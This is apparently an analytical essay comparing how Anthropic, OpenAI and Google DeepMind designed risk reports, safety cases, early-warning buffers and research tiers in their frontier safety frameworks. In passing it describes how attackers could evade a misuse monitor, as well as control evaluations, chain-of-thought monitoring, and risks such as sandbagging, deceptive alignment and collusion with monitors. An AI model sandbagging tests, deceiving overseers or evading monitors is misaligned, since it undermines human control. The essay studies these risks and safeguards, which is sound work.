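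Google DeepMind has not adopted the two-report design. In November 2025 it published a Frontier Safety Framework report on its model Gemini 3 Pro, which goes through the framework's areas of risk and assesses the model against the Critical Capability Levels. Google's later report on Gemini 4 Argon is also a single document, and its title, *Safety & Security Report*, resembles the name of the model report in the EU code. Google assesses risk both before and after safeguards, so it considers both of the questions that Anthropic separated, but any developer with capability thresholds and required safeguards would have to do that. Nothing in this arrangement suggests Google took it from Anthropic or OpenAI.

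### Anthropic replaces the pair

The third edition of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, mentions Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports only in the list of past changes. Anthropic replaced them with Risk Reports, which cover capabilities, threats and safeguards together and give an overall assessment of the risk.

Anthropic (2026) traces the Risk Report back to the company's Safeguards Report of May 2025, which it calls a "proto-Risk Report". It says that writing the earlier report helped the company understand the risks and explain them to the public. Anthropic wanted to do this more systematically, and to show how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the protections against that harm fit together, which readers of two separate reports would have to work out for themselves.

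Anthropic's account of the wider rewrite suggests another reason, although the company doesn't connect it to the reports. Anthropic had expected capability thresholds to be much clearer than they were. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. But passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

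This made the original Capability Report difficult to use, because its purpose was to show that a threshold was far away, and Anthropic could no longer show that in biology. The Safeguards Report had a similar problem, because it was supposed to show that Anthropic had met a particular standard, but the new policy stopped defining fixed standards for future models. Anthropic can still write a report directly on the level of risk when the threshold is unclear and the list of required safeguards is not fixed.

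Anthropic had already tried something similar for a different risk. In October 2025, it completed a pilot report on the danger that Claude Opus 4 would itself take harmful actions leading to a catastrophe (Anthropic, 2025). An internal team and METR reviewed the report, and Anthropic published their reviews with it. The policy did not require any of this, because Opus 4 had not reached the relevant threshold for AI research, but Anthropic wanted to practise the kind of argument it expected to need for later models.

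A Risk Report covers much more than either of the old documents. Anthropic must explain how it chose the threats, present its evidence on each model and describe how well the safeguards work. It must then assess the remaining risk from each threat, give an overall judgement and say whether the benefits justify the risk. It must also report changes to its safeguards since the last report and any goals it failed to meet. OpenAI had made the remaining risk part of its Safeguards Report ten months earlier. Anthropic may have noticed this, but it credits only its own earlier report. The only sign of a link is the order of publication.

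The timing also changed. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, so the report no longer has to accompany each decision to deploy a model. If Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks. For some models that it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do so after finding that they pose significantly greater risks. In the next Risk Report, Anthropic reviews whether its decisions on those models still seem reasonable.

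Under Anthropic's 2024 design, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust received the report before a deployment went ahead. They now receive the Risk Report promptly after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, which is a real loss. Their explicit approval is necessary only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on comparing Anthropic's risks with those from other developers.

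The public now gets more, however, because Anthropic publishes the report itself, with redactions, rather than the summaries it had previously promised. Anthropic has since committed to marking every redaction in the public version and trying to give a brief reason for each. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete text, and the rest of the regular-clearance staff receive a version with minimal redactions.

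Anthropic must also arrange a full external review when a report covers models above its threshold for automated research and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. The reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, receive a nearly complete version of the report and publish their own assessment, including any disagreement with Anthropic's conclusions. When Anthropic introduced these rules, it said that its models at the time did not yet require such a review, though it was already running trials.

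OpenAI still officially bases deployment decisions on Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports, which Anthropic has abandoned, because version 2 of OpenAI's framework remains in force. OpenAI plans to replace that version and has not said whether it will keep the reports. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold, and it left the detailed safeguards for that level to be written later. It then classified Astra as Critical under version 2, which has no detailed standard for judging a Safeguards Report on such a model.

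## How did safety cases enter the three frameworks?

Anthropic designed its Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports as arguments for a conclusion, an approach it took from safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, open to review, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also includes the setting in its definition. A case for a model that runs only on its developer's servers would not cover the same model once anyone could download it.

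### Claim, argument and evidence

Suppose a company wants to release a model that knows enough biology to help a novice make a weapon. A much simplified safety case might go like this:

- Claim: a novice using the model on the company's servers can't get enough help to make a weapon.
- Argument: the novice would need 40 dangerous answers, and the company would close the account before giving that many.
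- Evidence: in trials, the monitoring system caught one in five dangerous exchanges.

If the monitor has an independent one-in-five chance of catching each exchange, the chance that it misses all 40 is 0.8^40, or about 1 in 7,500. A reviewer could accept the trial results and still reject the case. An attacker who finds wording that the monitor misses once will probably get past it every time, so the 40 chances aren't independent. The attacker could also open 40 accounts and ask one question from each, losing about eight accounts but still getting the answers. The company would then have to improve its safeguards or show that opening so many accounts is very difficult.

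*Safety Cases*, a paper from March 2024, adapts the method to advanced AI. Developers first divide the system into parts, such as an AI agent and the classifier that monitors its outputs. They then argue that each part is unlikely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself, and that interactions between the parts are also unlikely to cause one. The paper follows UK standards in summarising the case with goal structuring notation, a flow chart of claims.

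### From one optional level to every misuse threshold

Google DeepMind published its first framework, the *Frontier Safety Framework*, two months after that paper. This 2024 edition had four levels of deployment safeguards, numbered 0 to 3, and Level 2 was called "Safety case with red team validation". A red team is a group of testers who act as attackers. At Level 2, Google would use a safety case to set a target for how robust the safeguards had to be, and would release the model only after showing that they met it. The aim was to keep the number of incidents below a limit set in advance.

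Google used the safety case to decide how good its safeguards had to be, whereas developers normally use one at the end to argue that their safeguards are good enough. Google also described its options as illustrative and had not yet matched the levels to its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), so no particular threshold required a safety case.

Anthropic applied the method to capabilities as well in October 2024. Its change log said that safety case methodologies had inspired its new way of assessing capabilities and safeguards. The "affirmative case" in a Capability Report is an inability argument, because it depends on what the model cannot do. Google DeepMind had used its early-warning tests to assess this.

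Google DeepMind made safety cases a standard requirement in February 2025. Under version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), the company has to write one for every misuse CCL that a model reaches. Staff develop safeguards, test them and present their assessment as a safety case, which takes into account how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do. A governance body then decides whether the case is adequate. After release, Google updates the case based on further red-teaming and changes in its understanding of the threats.

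Google says it derived this process from the old Level 2 and thought it worth extending to all CCLs. A footnote defines a safety case as an "assessable argument" that the company has reduced the severe risks to an appropriate level. It refers readers to the paper by Buhl and colleagues and to a template from the UK government's AI testing body, the AI Security Institute, then called the AI Safety Institute.

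### OpenAI's claims

The phrase "safety case" does not appear in version 2 of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, although "Safeguards case" appears once. OpenAI nevertheless set out the main elements of a safety case in tables that match claims with safeguards and ways of testing them. For malicious users, it gives three claims:

| Claim | Example of a safeguard | Example of evidence |
|---|---|---|
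| Robustness: users cannot get the dangerous help. | OpenAI trains the model to refuse and to resist jailbreaks. | How often expert attackers succeed with given resources |
| Usage monitoring: OpenAI stops misuse before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale. | Automated systems block requests and pass difficult cases to staff. | How accurately the systems detect harmful use |
| Trust-based access: the people with access will not use the model to cause severe harm. | OpenAI verifies customers' identities. | Signs of abuse as OpenAI gradually widens access |

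OpenAI has to address every plausible known route to severe harm with at least one claim. For each safeguard, it chooses how to measure effectiveness and what level the safeguard must reach. It presents the table entries as examples, so a release may rely on different safeguards and tests. Another table covers misaligned models, with claims ranging from a model's inability to act on its own to reliable oversight of its actions.

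Because one claim may be enough, OpenAI could give a small group of vetted customers a model that refuses very little and rely on trust-based access. Anthropic also allowed weaker safeguards for trusted users if other controls gave equivalent assurance. But this was one of seven criteria in its ASL-3 deployment standard, and the Safeguards Report had to address all seven.

### Borrowing or a common source?

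The evidence best supports outside research as Google DeepMind's source for safety cases. Google introduces the citations in its 2025 footnote with "See also, for reference", which is weaker than saying it took the method from those works. But it also thanks the UK institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, where Buhl and colleagues worked, for their input to the framework. It cites Anthropic's policy only as general background.

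Google could take only the general form of a safety case from the template. The template is for inability arguments, but Google cites it in connection with models that have already reached a CCL, so it can't argue that they lack the capability and would have to argue from its safeguards instead. The template would suit Anthropic's Capability Report better, but Anthropic doesn't cite it.

These outside works also can't explain the first appearance of safety cases in Google's framework. Buhl and colleagues published their paper in October 2024, five months after FSF 1.0 and in the same month as RSP 2.0. *Safety Cases* came out early enough to influence both frameworks, but neither cites it, and Google's Level 2 does not use its division into parts or its flow chart. Staff who knew how aviation or nuclear power handles risk could have thought of using a safety case without reading a paper on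 AI.

Anthropic may have noticed Google DeepMind's Level 2, but the only evidence for this is the order of publication. Anthropic names the general method as its inspiration, and applied it to a question that Google had not used it for. Anthropic also says it designed the policy in the spirit of METR's work and of government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. This statement is too general to show that the UK institute influenced the affirmative cases.

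Part of OpenAI's approach probably came through Anthropic's two reports, though its specific claims are harder to trace. OpenAI and Anthropic both list "rapid remediation" of jailbreaks, rewards for outsiders who find them, and access for trusted users, but these are ordinary ideas in computer security. OpenAI's required level of effectiveness for each safeguard also resembles the robustness target in FSF 1.0. However, OpenAI doesn't credit Google DeepMind for this, and any team that tests safeguards has to decide what counts as a pass.

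The three companies' shared use of an older method therefore explains the spread of safety cases better than a chain of copying that began with Google DeepMind. However, OpenAI acknowledges Anthropic's example for its use of reports to present the argument.

### Who can hold up a release?

The three labs gave these arguments different amounts of power over their decisions.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
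|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the argument | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The "appropriate corporate governance body" | The Safety Advisory Group advises, and company leadership decides. |
| What depends on approval | Release and further training above a threshold | General release | Release at High, and also development at Critical |
| What happens later | The executives reapprove the safeguards at least once a year. | Google updates the case as tests and threats change. | OpenAI reviews safeguards if it finds evidence that they are not working. |

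Google's rule applies only to "general availability", meaning public release for production use without significant restrictions. A trial with a small group of selected customers could therefore begin before the governance body approves the safety case.

Anthropic was the most specific about what it would do if it could not meet the required standard. It could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not possible, it would withdraw the model and offer a less capable one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights.

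All three labs left the decision to people inside the company, and none of the frameworks required an outsider to approve the case before release.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI adopted the term in September 2026, when it proposed using safety cases to decide whether training should continue. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, it said developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, this documentation would be good enough to count as a safety case. OpenAI called this goal an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

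According to 卜's report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documentation must cover efforts to prevent misaligned behaviour, containment of the model and real-time monitoring. Another team member looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent, and the people running the training must respond. Three senior leaders, for research, safety and science, then review the case, and each can veto the run. Training stops automatically if staff do not acknowledge a priority alert within a set time. OpenAI must also have a plan for pausing all affected runs if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the case.

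The vetoes are a significant change from the April 2025 framework, in which the advisory group could not block a decision. The guidelines also apply earlier than that framework, which requires safeguards during development only for models at the Critical threshold. In 2024, Anthropic had made some further training depend on its safeguards, but it needed to meet only the security standard to continue. OpenAI's guidelines also cover what the model itself might do during training. OpenAI named aviation and nuclear power as its standard of comparison, which again suggests an outside source for the idea.

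In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. One of his worries was the reliance on lists of risks, since a developer can address every item and still miss a danger that nobody thought to include. He also wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes, so that one layer of management would not hold sole power to stop a run.

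By 18 November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. A model now needs a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before external release. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that two days earlier OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors and said their work would complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, will test claims about whether models try to undermine their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish its findings, though OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. This arrangement lets outsiders challenge parts of OpenAI's argument but doesn't let them veto training.

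OpenAI then proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever their models are about to pass an agreed capability limit. For the first limit, they suggest focusing on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing, which OpenAI has found harder as capabilities grow. The proposal leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

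## Who first set warning levels below the dangerous level, and how did they spread?

Safeguards and safety cases take time to prepare, so a lab needs warning before a model becomes dangerous. A test that is triggered only at the capability threshold can't provide that warning, because models keep improving between rounds of testing. The labs therefore looked for an early-warning threshold, a test result below the capability threshold. The distance between the two is the safety buffer.

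Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can score 80 out of 100 on a hypothetical biology test, and models gain up to 20 points between rounds of testing. If the alarm goes off at 80, a model that scores 79 won't trigger it and could reach 99 before the next test. If the alarm goes off at 60, a model that scores 59 could reach at most 79 by then. With faster progress or less frequent tests, the lab would have to set the alarm lower.

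Anthropic explained in 2023 why it might overshoot a threshold without an earlier warning level. Developers train models in discrete sizes, evaluating a model partway through training takes effort, and serious tests are slow because they probably require fine-tuning. A finished model can also become more capable when someone, possibly a thief who stole the weights, writes better prompts, connects it to tools or fine-tunes it further.

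### An idea from several labs

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* had described this kind of testing in May 2023, four months before the first safety framework. Its lead author, Toby Shevlane, and many of his co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, but the group also included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. They proposed testing whether a model has dangerous abilities and whether it is inclined to use them. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue training, how to release the model and how tightly to secure it. They could also test weaker models for early signs of danger before a large training run. Google DeepMind announced the paper as "An early warning system for novel AI risks".

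Because of this joint authorship, people at all three labs knew the idea before any of them had a framework. Early-warning tests in a later framework are therefore little evidence by themselves that one lab borrowed from another. Google DeepMind also had its own work to draw on. In its 2024 framework, Google linked to the announcement of the paper and thanked Shevlane for his contribution.

Anthropic was connected to the paper through ARC, whose founder, Paul Christiano, co-wrote it. Anthropic said it had designed its first policy in the spirit of a framework that Christiano and ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, were developing. In remarks for the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, Anthropic credited ARC with first suggesting responsible scaling policies, and described its own version as testing "at regular intervals along the compute scaling curve".

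Anthropic was the first of the three labs to publish a rule for how often to test and how early the warning should come, though it was not the first to propose early warnings.

### The numbers

The labs' first frameworks contained these rules:

| Framework | Growth in effective compute before the next test | Time before the next test | Safety buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | Three months | 6x |
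| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x | No fixed period | No figure |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | Three months of fine-tuning progress | 6x |

With a 6x buffer, the warning comes when a model has one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would reach the capability threshold. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the 4x interval so that training could safely continue while staff ran the tests.

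Suppose Anthropic tests a model with effective compute C, and the model does not trigger the warning. If the buffer is accurate, the capability threshold must lie beyond 6C. Anthropic would test again at 4C, when effective compute could still grow by a factor of at least 1.5 (6C/4C) before the model reached the threshold. Google would test again at 6C, when the model could, in the worst case, already be reaching the threshold.

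The margin is smallest when a model only just avoids triggering the warning at one test and then triggers it at the next. When the warning goes off, the distance to the threshold is between 1.5x and 6x under Anthropic's rule and between 1x and 6x under Google's. The geometric midpoint is 3x for Anthropic and about 2.4x for Google. Google's rule would often leave time to act, but it could not guarantee any.

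In 2024 Anthropic estimated that effective compute at the frontier had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018, multiplying 4.2 for additional computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. At that average rate, a margin of 1.5x would last about six weeks. Anthropic hoped at the time to finish a comprehensive assessment within about a month, so the margin would have been just large enough, though a single fast training run could use it up sooner.

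With separate limits on computation and time, a model can stay within both and still improve by more than the buffer covers. At the same estimated rate of 3x a year, improvements made after training add about 1.3x in three months. If a model comes close to both limits before the next test, its total gain is 4 × 1.3, or about 5.3x, under Anthropic's rule, which is within the 6x buffer. Under Google's rule the gain is 6 × 1.3, or about 7.9x, which exceeds the buffer even though either kind of progress alone would fit within it.

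Google's wording makes its rule somewhat safer than these figures suggest. Google wanted to be confident that its tests would give a warning before a model came within 6x of a Critical Capability Level (CCL), so 6x was its minimum buffer, whereas for Anthropic 6x was a target. Google could have gained some margin by choosing more cautious tests, though the rule didn't require it to.

### What happened after a warning

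Anthropic's policy specified what to do next. If the security measures for the next safety level were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue training. Otherwise it would pause training and investigate whether the test had been too cautious. If the model was not close to the next level, Anthropic would design new tests and update the policy before resuming training. If the model was close, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined the next level and put its security measures in place.

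Anthropic also planned for the possibility that the buffer would fail. If a model had already passed the threshold during training, staff would immediately lock down access to the weights, and a group including the chief executive and the head of information security would decide whether to delete them. If Anthropic discovered that it had underestimated a model already in use, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether.

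Google left more to be decided after a warning. It would then write a response plan based on the test results and the CCL in question. If safeguards were not ready, it could pause development or deployment, or use more precise tests to find out how close the model was to the CCL.

OpenAI had no numerical buffer. If it relied only on test results, a model just below a threshold could overshoot it by almost 2x in effective compute before the next test. But OpenAI's scale from low to critical was meant to help it "get in front of escalating threats", and a medium grade was a sign that high might be next. OpenAI's restrictions also applied when it forecast that a model would reach a high or critical grade, so it could begin strengthening security before the model got there.

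To make those forecasts, OpenAI planned to study how dangerous capabilities grow with scale, and the Preparedness team would summarise the evidence for an "early warning" when necessary. Good forecasts could work better than a fixed multiple, but if they were poor, OpenAI could rely only on frequent testing, because no one had measured the distance between the medium and high risk levels.

### Did Google copy Anthropic's 6x?

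Google's plan matches Anthropic's in so many details that coincidence is unlikely. Both companies chose a buffer of 6x, measured it in effective compute and called it a "safety buffer". Both also planned to test every three months because of improvements from fine-tuning. Many companies plan by the quarter, so the shared interval is weak evidence of borrowing. The shared multiple is stronger evidence, because two, four or ten would have been at least as obvious a choice as six.

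Google had also seen Anthropic's policy, which it cites in a footnote about the broader discussion of such frameworks. The same footnote cites OpenAI, METR and a UK government paper, so the citation doesn't show where the number came from.

A team could have an independent reason for choosing six. Google estimated that a sixfold increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. If a lab scales model size and training data equally, such an increase multiplies each by the square root of six, or about 2.45. The team might see that as a natural step between models and decide to test at each step. This could explain the interval, but not why the buffer is also six or why the other details match.

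A better alternative explanation is that the same advisers could have suggested the figure to both companies. Anthropic thanked METR's predecessor at ARC for "substantial advice and collaboration", and Google thanked METR for its expertise.

Google's rule differed from Anthropic's in using a factor of six for the testing interval as well as the buffer, and in how it defined effective compute. Anthropic proposed tracking effective compute by a model's performance, such as its prediction error on a test set. Google described a single metric that combines model size, data, algorithmic progress and computation using scaling laws, which are formulas relating a model's performance to its size and training. A sixfold increase may therefore not be exactly the same size under the two definitions.

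The repeated numbers are still a textual match, and Anthropic's policy is the most likely source because it was published earlier and Google cites it. If Google did borrow the figure, it kept the size of the buffer but not the interval shorter than the buffer that made Anthropic's rule work.

The evidence that OpenAI borrowed from Anthropic is weaker. Three months before OpenAI promised to test at every doubling, Anthropic had suggested testing "every 2x in effective compute" for its higher safety levels. OpenAI praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, so it had probably read Anthropic's. But doubling is the most obvious interval to choose, and AI researchers were already using the term "effective compute", so the only evidence that OpenAI took the 2x figure from Anthropic is that Anthropic suggested it first.

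### The retreat from numbers

Anthropic was also the first to abandon the fixed buffer. In October 2024 it removed the 6x figure, kept the 4x interval, and extended the time limit from three months to six. It had found that testing every three months forced teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and over improving their methods. It said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict the right buffer size with confidence, although this was "still an aspirational goal".

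A 6x buffer is hard to set accurately because the lab has to know how a model that just triggers the warning would behave with six times the effective compute. No one knows this until somebody trains the larger model, and the buffer is supposed to make that training safe. The lab can extrapolate from smaller models, but a new training method may break the trend. Anthropic also called its method of measuring effective compute an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

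In any case, Anthropic could not have safely doubled the time limit to six months without changing anything else. By its own informal estimate, improvements after training add about 3x a year, or about 1.7x in six months. Combined with a 4x increase in effective compute, that makes about 6.9x, which is more than the old buffer allowed. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the change.

Anthropic kept the idea of an early warning but, in effect, replaced the fixed buffer with a judgement about each model. It still defined evaluations as tests "intended to trigger before a model actually reaches a dangerous capability", and it added a checkpoint for autonomous software work as an early sign of more dangerous abilities. The informal forecasts in its comprehensive assessments now served part of the buffer's purpose. If a model was just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer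 could limit further training to less than the usual 4x.

Google removed its numbers four months later. In version 2.0, it said only that it would test its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any model that might be exceptionally more capable than earlier ones. It now set the warning at an "alert threshold", the point at which a model may reach a CCL before the next round of tests.

The 2024 version had described this threshold in nearly the same sentence but called it a "pass" condition, an awkward term for a result that means danger. So Google kept the function of its early-warning tests but dropped the figures. It also said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if rapid progress made the buffer "no longer adequate". This makes the rule more flexible and addresses the weakness in the old arithmetic, provided Google notices in time that the buffer is too small.

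Google may never have fully applied the old numbers. In May 2024 it said it was piloting the framework and aimed to implement it by early 2025, and on 4 February 2025 it published the version without the numbers. The section on testing gives no reason for the change. Only the order of events suggests that Google was following Anthropic.

OpenAI dropped its 2x rule in April 2025. It said that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities with less training than before, which made it possible to release better models more often. This explanation did not mention the 2x rule, but the rule would have suited such models poorly, because a lab that waits for its compute to double may test too late if a model can become much more capable with little extra training. OpenAI instead tied testing mainly to new deployments, such as every frontier model it planned to release. It could also test a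 model during development if forecasts suggested a severe risk before release.

OpenAI set scores in advance for its automated tests and called them "indicative thresholds". A model that reaches one may already be at the dangerous level, whereas a model that reaches Google's similarly named alert threshold may get to that level before the next test. In the invented biology test, Google's definition requires an alarm at 60, while OpenAI's would allow one at 80.

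OpenAI could still choose a cautious score or act early in other ways. It treated any single measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because users might later get more out of the model. It would also start work on safeguards if a model appeared likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. For AI self-improvement, OpenAI described the High threshold as an "earlier milestone" by which it must have made significant progress on the safety research and security that Critical would require. High therefore serves partly as a warning level for Critical, but it also has its own security requirements.

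There is no good evidence that OpenAI took indicative thresholds from Google. OpenAI had time to read version 2.0 of Google's framework, but any lab that uses automated tests has to decide which scores need attention. The two companies also chose different names, and OpenAI left out the forward-looking part that defined Google's version.

By mid-2026, Anthropic had removed the remaining interval too. It now times its Risk Reports mainly by the calendar and no longer has a rule based on a multiple of effective compute. Anthropic says it can't specify far in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. But it suggests that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds below its level for automated research, with less demanding safeguards, which would bring back a form of warning level.

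The labs had good reasons to distrust their early numbers, and a precise buffer that no one can justify may create false confidence. But the numbers allowed outsiders to check a rule, and anyone could have found the missing margin in Google's first framework with simple arithmetic. Outsiders can't check a buffer when Google calls it adequate but doesn't give its size. The review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises the whole framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

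### Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and exist only "in certain domains". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* lists them as one of the main improvements in the new version.

An alert threshold is a test result indicating that a model may be close to a CCL, whereas a TCL is a level of ability in its own right, against which Google can assess a model even if no CCL is near. A model will normally reach a TCL before the higher CCL, so a TCL can also provide advance notice, but the gap between the two levels need not depend on when the next test takes place.

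In its previous update, in September 2025, Google DeepMind sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the most rigorous governance and safeguards. It also said that it already applied protections before models reached a CCL. If CCLs cover only the most serious threats, a model can be worrying without reaching one. The lower TCLs might be useful because they give Google a formal way to record that.

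A TCL is a level that a model can reach within a domain, which is Google's term for a whole area of risk, such as cybersecurity. OpenAI's Tracked Categories have a similar name, but each one corresponds to a domain rather than to a level within it.

OpenAI's High threshold is a better comparison, since both companies now have a lower level beneath one called "critical". OpenAI had this arrangement first, and had been grading models on a rising scale since 2023. But Google's own first framework already had two CCLs for machine-learning research, one above the other, so it didn't need OpenAI's example to add a lower level elsewhere. The word "tracked" is too ordinary to count as a textual match, so the only evidence that Google borrowed from OpenAI here is that OpenAI did it first.

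## Who first listed risks to study without binding safeguards to them?

An early-warning threshold is only useful if the lab has also defined the dangerous level above it, and for some risks the labs could not do that. Suppose staff worry that a model might deliberately do badly on safety tests, which looks like a serious risk because it would make every other test result unreliable. They may not know how to detect this, how often it would have to happen to matter, or which safeguard would help. A made-up threshold would mean little, but if the lab leaves the risk out of its framework, outsiders can't see whether anyone is working on it.

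A research tier is a list of risks that a framework commits to study without yet setting full thresholds and safeguards for them. Anthropic published the first such list in October 2024, with cyber operations as its only entry. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published part of the idea earlier.

### The first versions

In its 2023 beta, OpenAI promised to look for catastrophic risks that nobody had identified yet, which it called "unknown unknowns". It said its list of four tracked categories was almost certainly incomplete. The Preparedness team had to follow new research, watch for misuse and argue for adding any category it thought necessary. For each proposal, the team would draft the new text and summarise the evidence for and against the addition. The proposal then went through the same process as a change of grade.

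The beta's sample Scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns, graded low both before and after safeguards. OpenAI said the entries were only illustrative, but a low grade here is hard to interpret, since nobody can test a model for a danger they haven't thought of.

In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Aleksander Madry of OpenAI said some of these risks are ones "we will never come up with when just sitting in the room". He said OpenAI would release models carefully and learn from what people did with them. That is a sensible way to find risks that begin with small incidents, but it works badly for risks whose first sign could be a disaster.

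OpenAI had promised to search for risks without naming any. In May 2024, Google published a list of future work that included AI systems that act against humans, and chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google was already testing its models for dangerous abilities with all three kinds of weapon, and called them "potential candidates for inclusion". It said that misaligned AI might require new tests and controls. But it only aimed to address these risks in later versions of its framework, and set no deadline or interim rules.

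*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, a commentary on this first version, pointed out that Google had left all its plans for misalignment to later work: "The current framework only targets misuse." It still argued that even a very incomplete framework was far better than none, because outsiders could criticise and help improve it.

In October 2024, Anthropic said it would maintain a list of capabilities that needed significant investigation and might require stronger safeguards than its existing ones. The list included cyber operations, defined as the ability to greatly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks, for example by finding chains of unknown software flaws. Anthropic promised to consult experts, run specialised tests and record any important results alongside its Capability Reports. It would also consider releasing models with this capability in stages or giving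 some users more access than others.

Anthropic said it didn't yet know where to set the threshold for dangerous cyber skills or what safeguards to require. It also thought stronger safeguards might be unnecessary, because defenders could use the same skills. The policy let Anthropic test for these skills either before or after releasing a model. Anthropic left persuasion off even this list, saying in a footnote that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include in its commitments.

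### Google DeepMind's exploratory section

In February 2025, Google moved misalignment from its list of future work to an "exploratory section" on deceptive alignment. It defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control, and took no position on how likely this was. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described deceptive models as a theoretical problem, while Google DeepMind (2025) advertised the section as an "industry leading approach".

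Google's section was much more specific than Anthropic's cyber entry. It defined two levels of instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out how to achieve a goal. At Level 1, a model is stealthy enough and understands its situation well enough that, without further safeguards, Google can't rule out that it could seriously undermine human control. Google's safeguard for this level was an automated monitor that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. At Level 2, Google can't rule this out even with the monitor.

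Google expected developers to argue either that the model was incapable of substantially undermining human control or that the monitor would catch it if it tried. The developer would check the second argument with a control evaluation. For example, testers might have a model try to hide sabotage in 100 pieces of code and count how many attempts the monitor caught. When a developer could no longer make either argument convincingly, the model was at Level 2. Google had no safeguard for that level and was still researching the problem.

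### OpenAI's Research Categories

OpenAI made the research tier a formal part of its framework in April 2025. It named five Research Categories:

- Long-range Autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.
- Sandbagging means performing differently on tests than under real conditions, so that the results mislead the testers.
- Autonomous Replication and Adaptation is the ability to survive, copy itself and gather resources while causing severe harm.
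- Undermining Safeguards covers deception, sabotage and collusion with the AI systems that are supposed to monitor the model.
- Nuclear and Radiological covers help with either kind of weapon.

A risk could belong here because OpenAI couldn't yet measure it rigorously, or because, like sandbagging, it caused no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards against other risks. Suppose a model scores 50 on a biology test, and researchers find that it may be hiding up to 30 points of ability. OpenAI suggests finding a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or using a cautious upper estimate, in this case 80.

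OpenAI also connected Long-range Autonomy to its binding rules. Once a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI suggests requiring a Safeguards Report on misalignment that shows why the model won't cause the harm by itself. The report can argue that the model can't act autonomously, using tests of Long-range Autonomy as evidence. This is awkward because OpenAI could use those tests to justify a release while saying that the threat models in this area are immature.

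The five forms compare as follows:

| Form | What the lab has to do | What would lead to a full threshold | What binds in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023: unknown unknowns | Look for new risks and report on them every month | Staff make a case for a new category, and leadership approves it. | Nothing specific to the new risk |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024: future work | Nothing definite; Google aims to address the risks later. | Google states no test. | Nothing |
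| Anthropic, October 2024: ongoing assessment | Consult experts, test models and record important results | Anthropic works out a threshold and safeguards for a later edition. | The duty to test, but no particular safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025: deceptive alignment | Watch for two levels of instrumental reasoning | Google states no test. | Little; Google says it "may" apply monitoring at Level 1. |
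| OpenAI, April 2025: Research Categories | Improve threat models and tests, and publish summaries where feasible | The risk meets OpenAI's five criteria for tracking. | Extra requirements for some models, though OpenAI lists them as a "potential response" |

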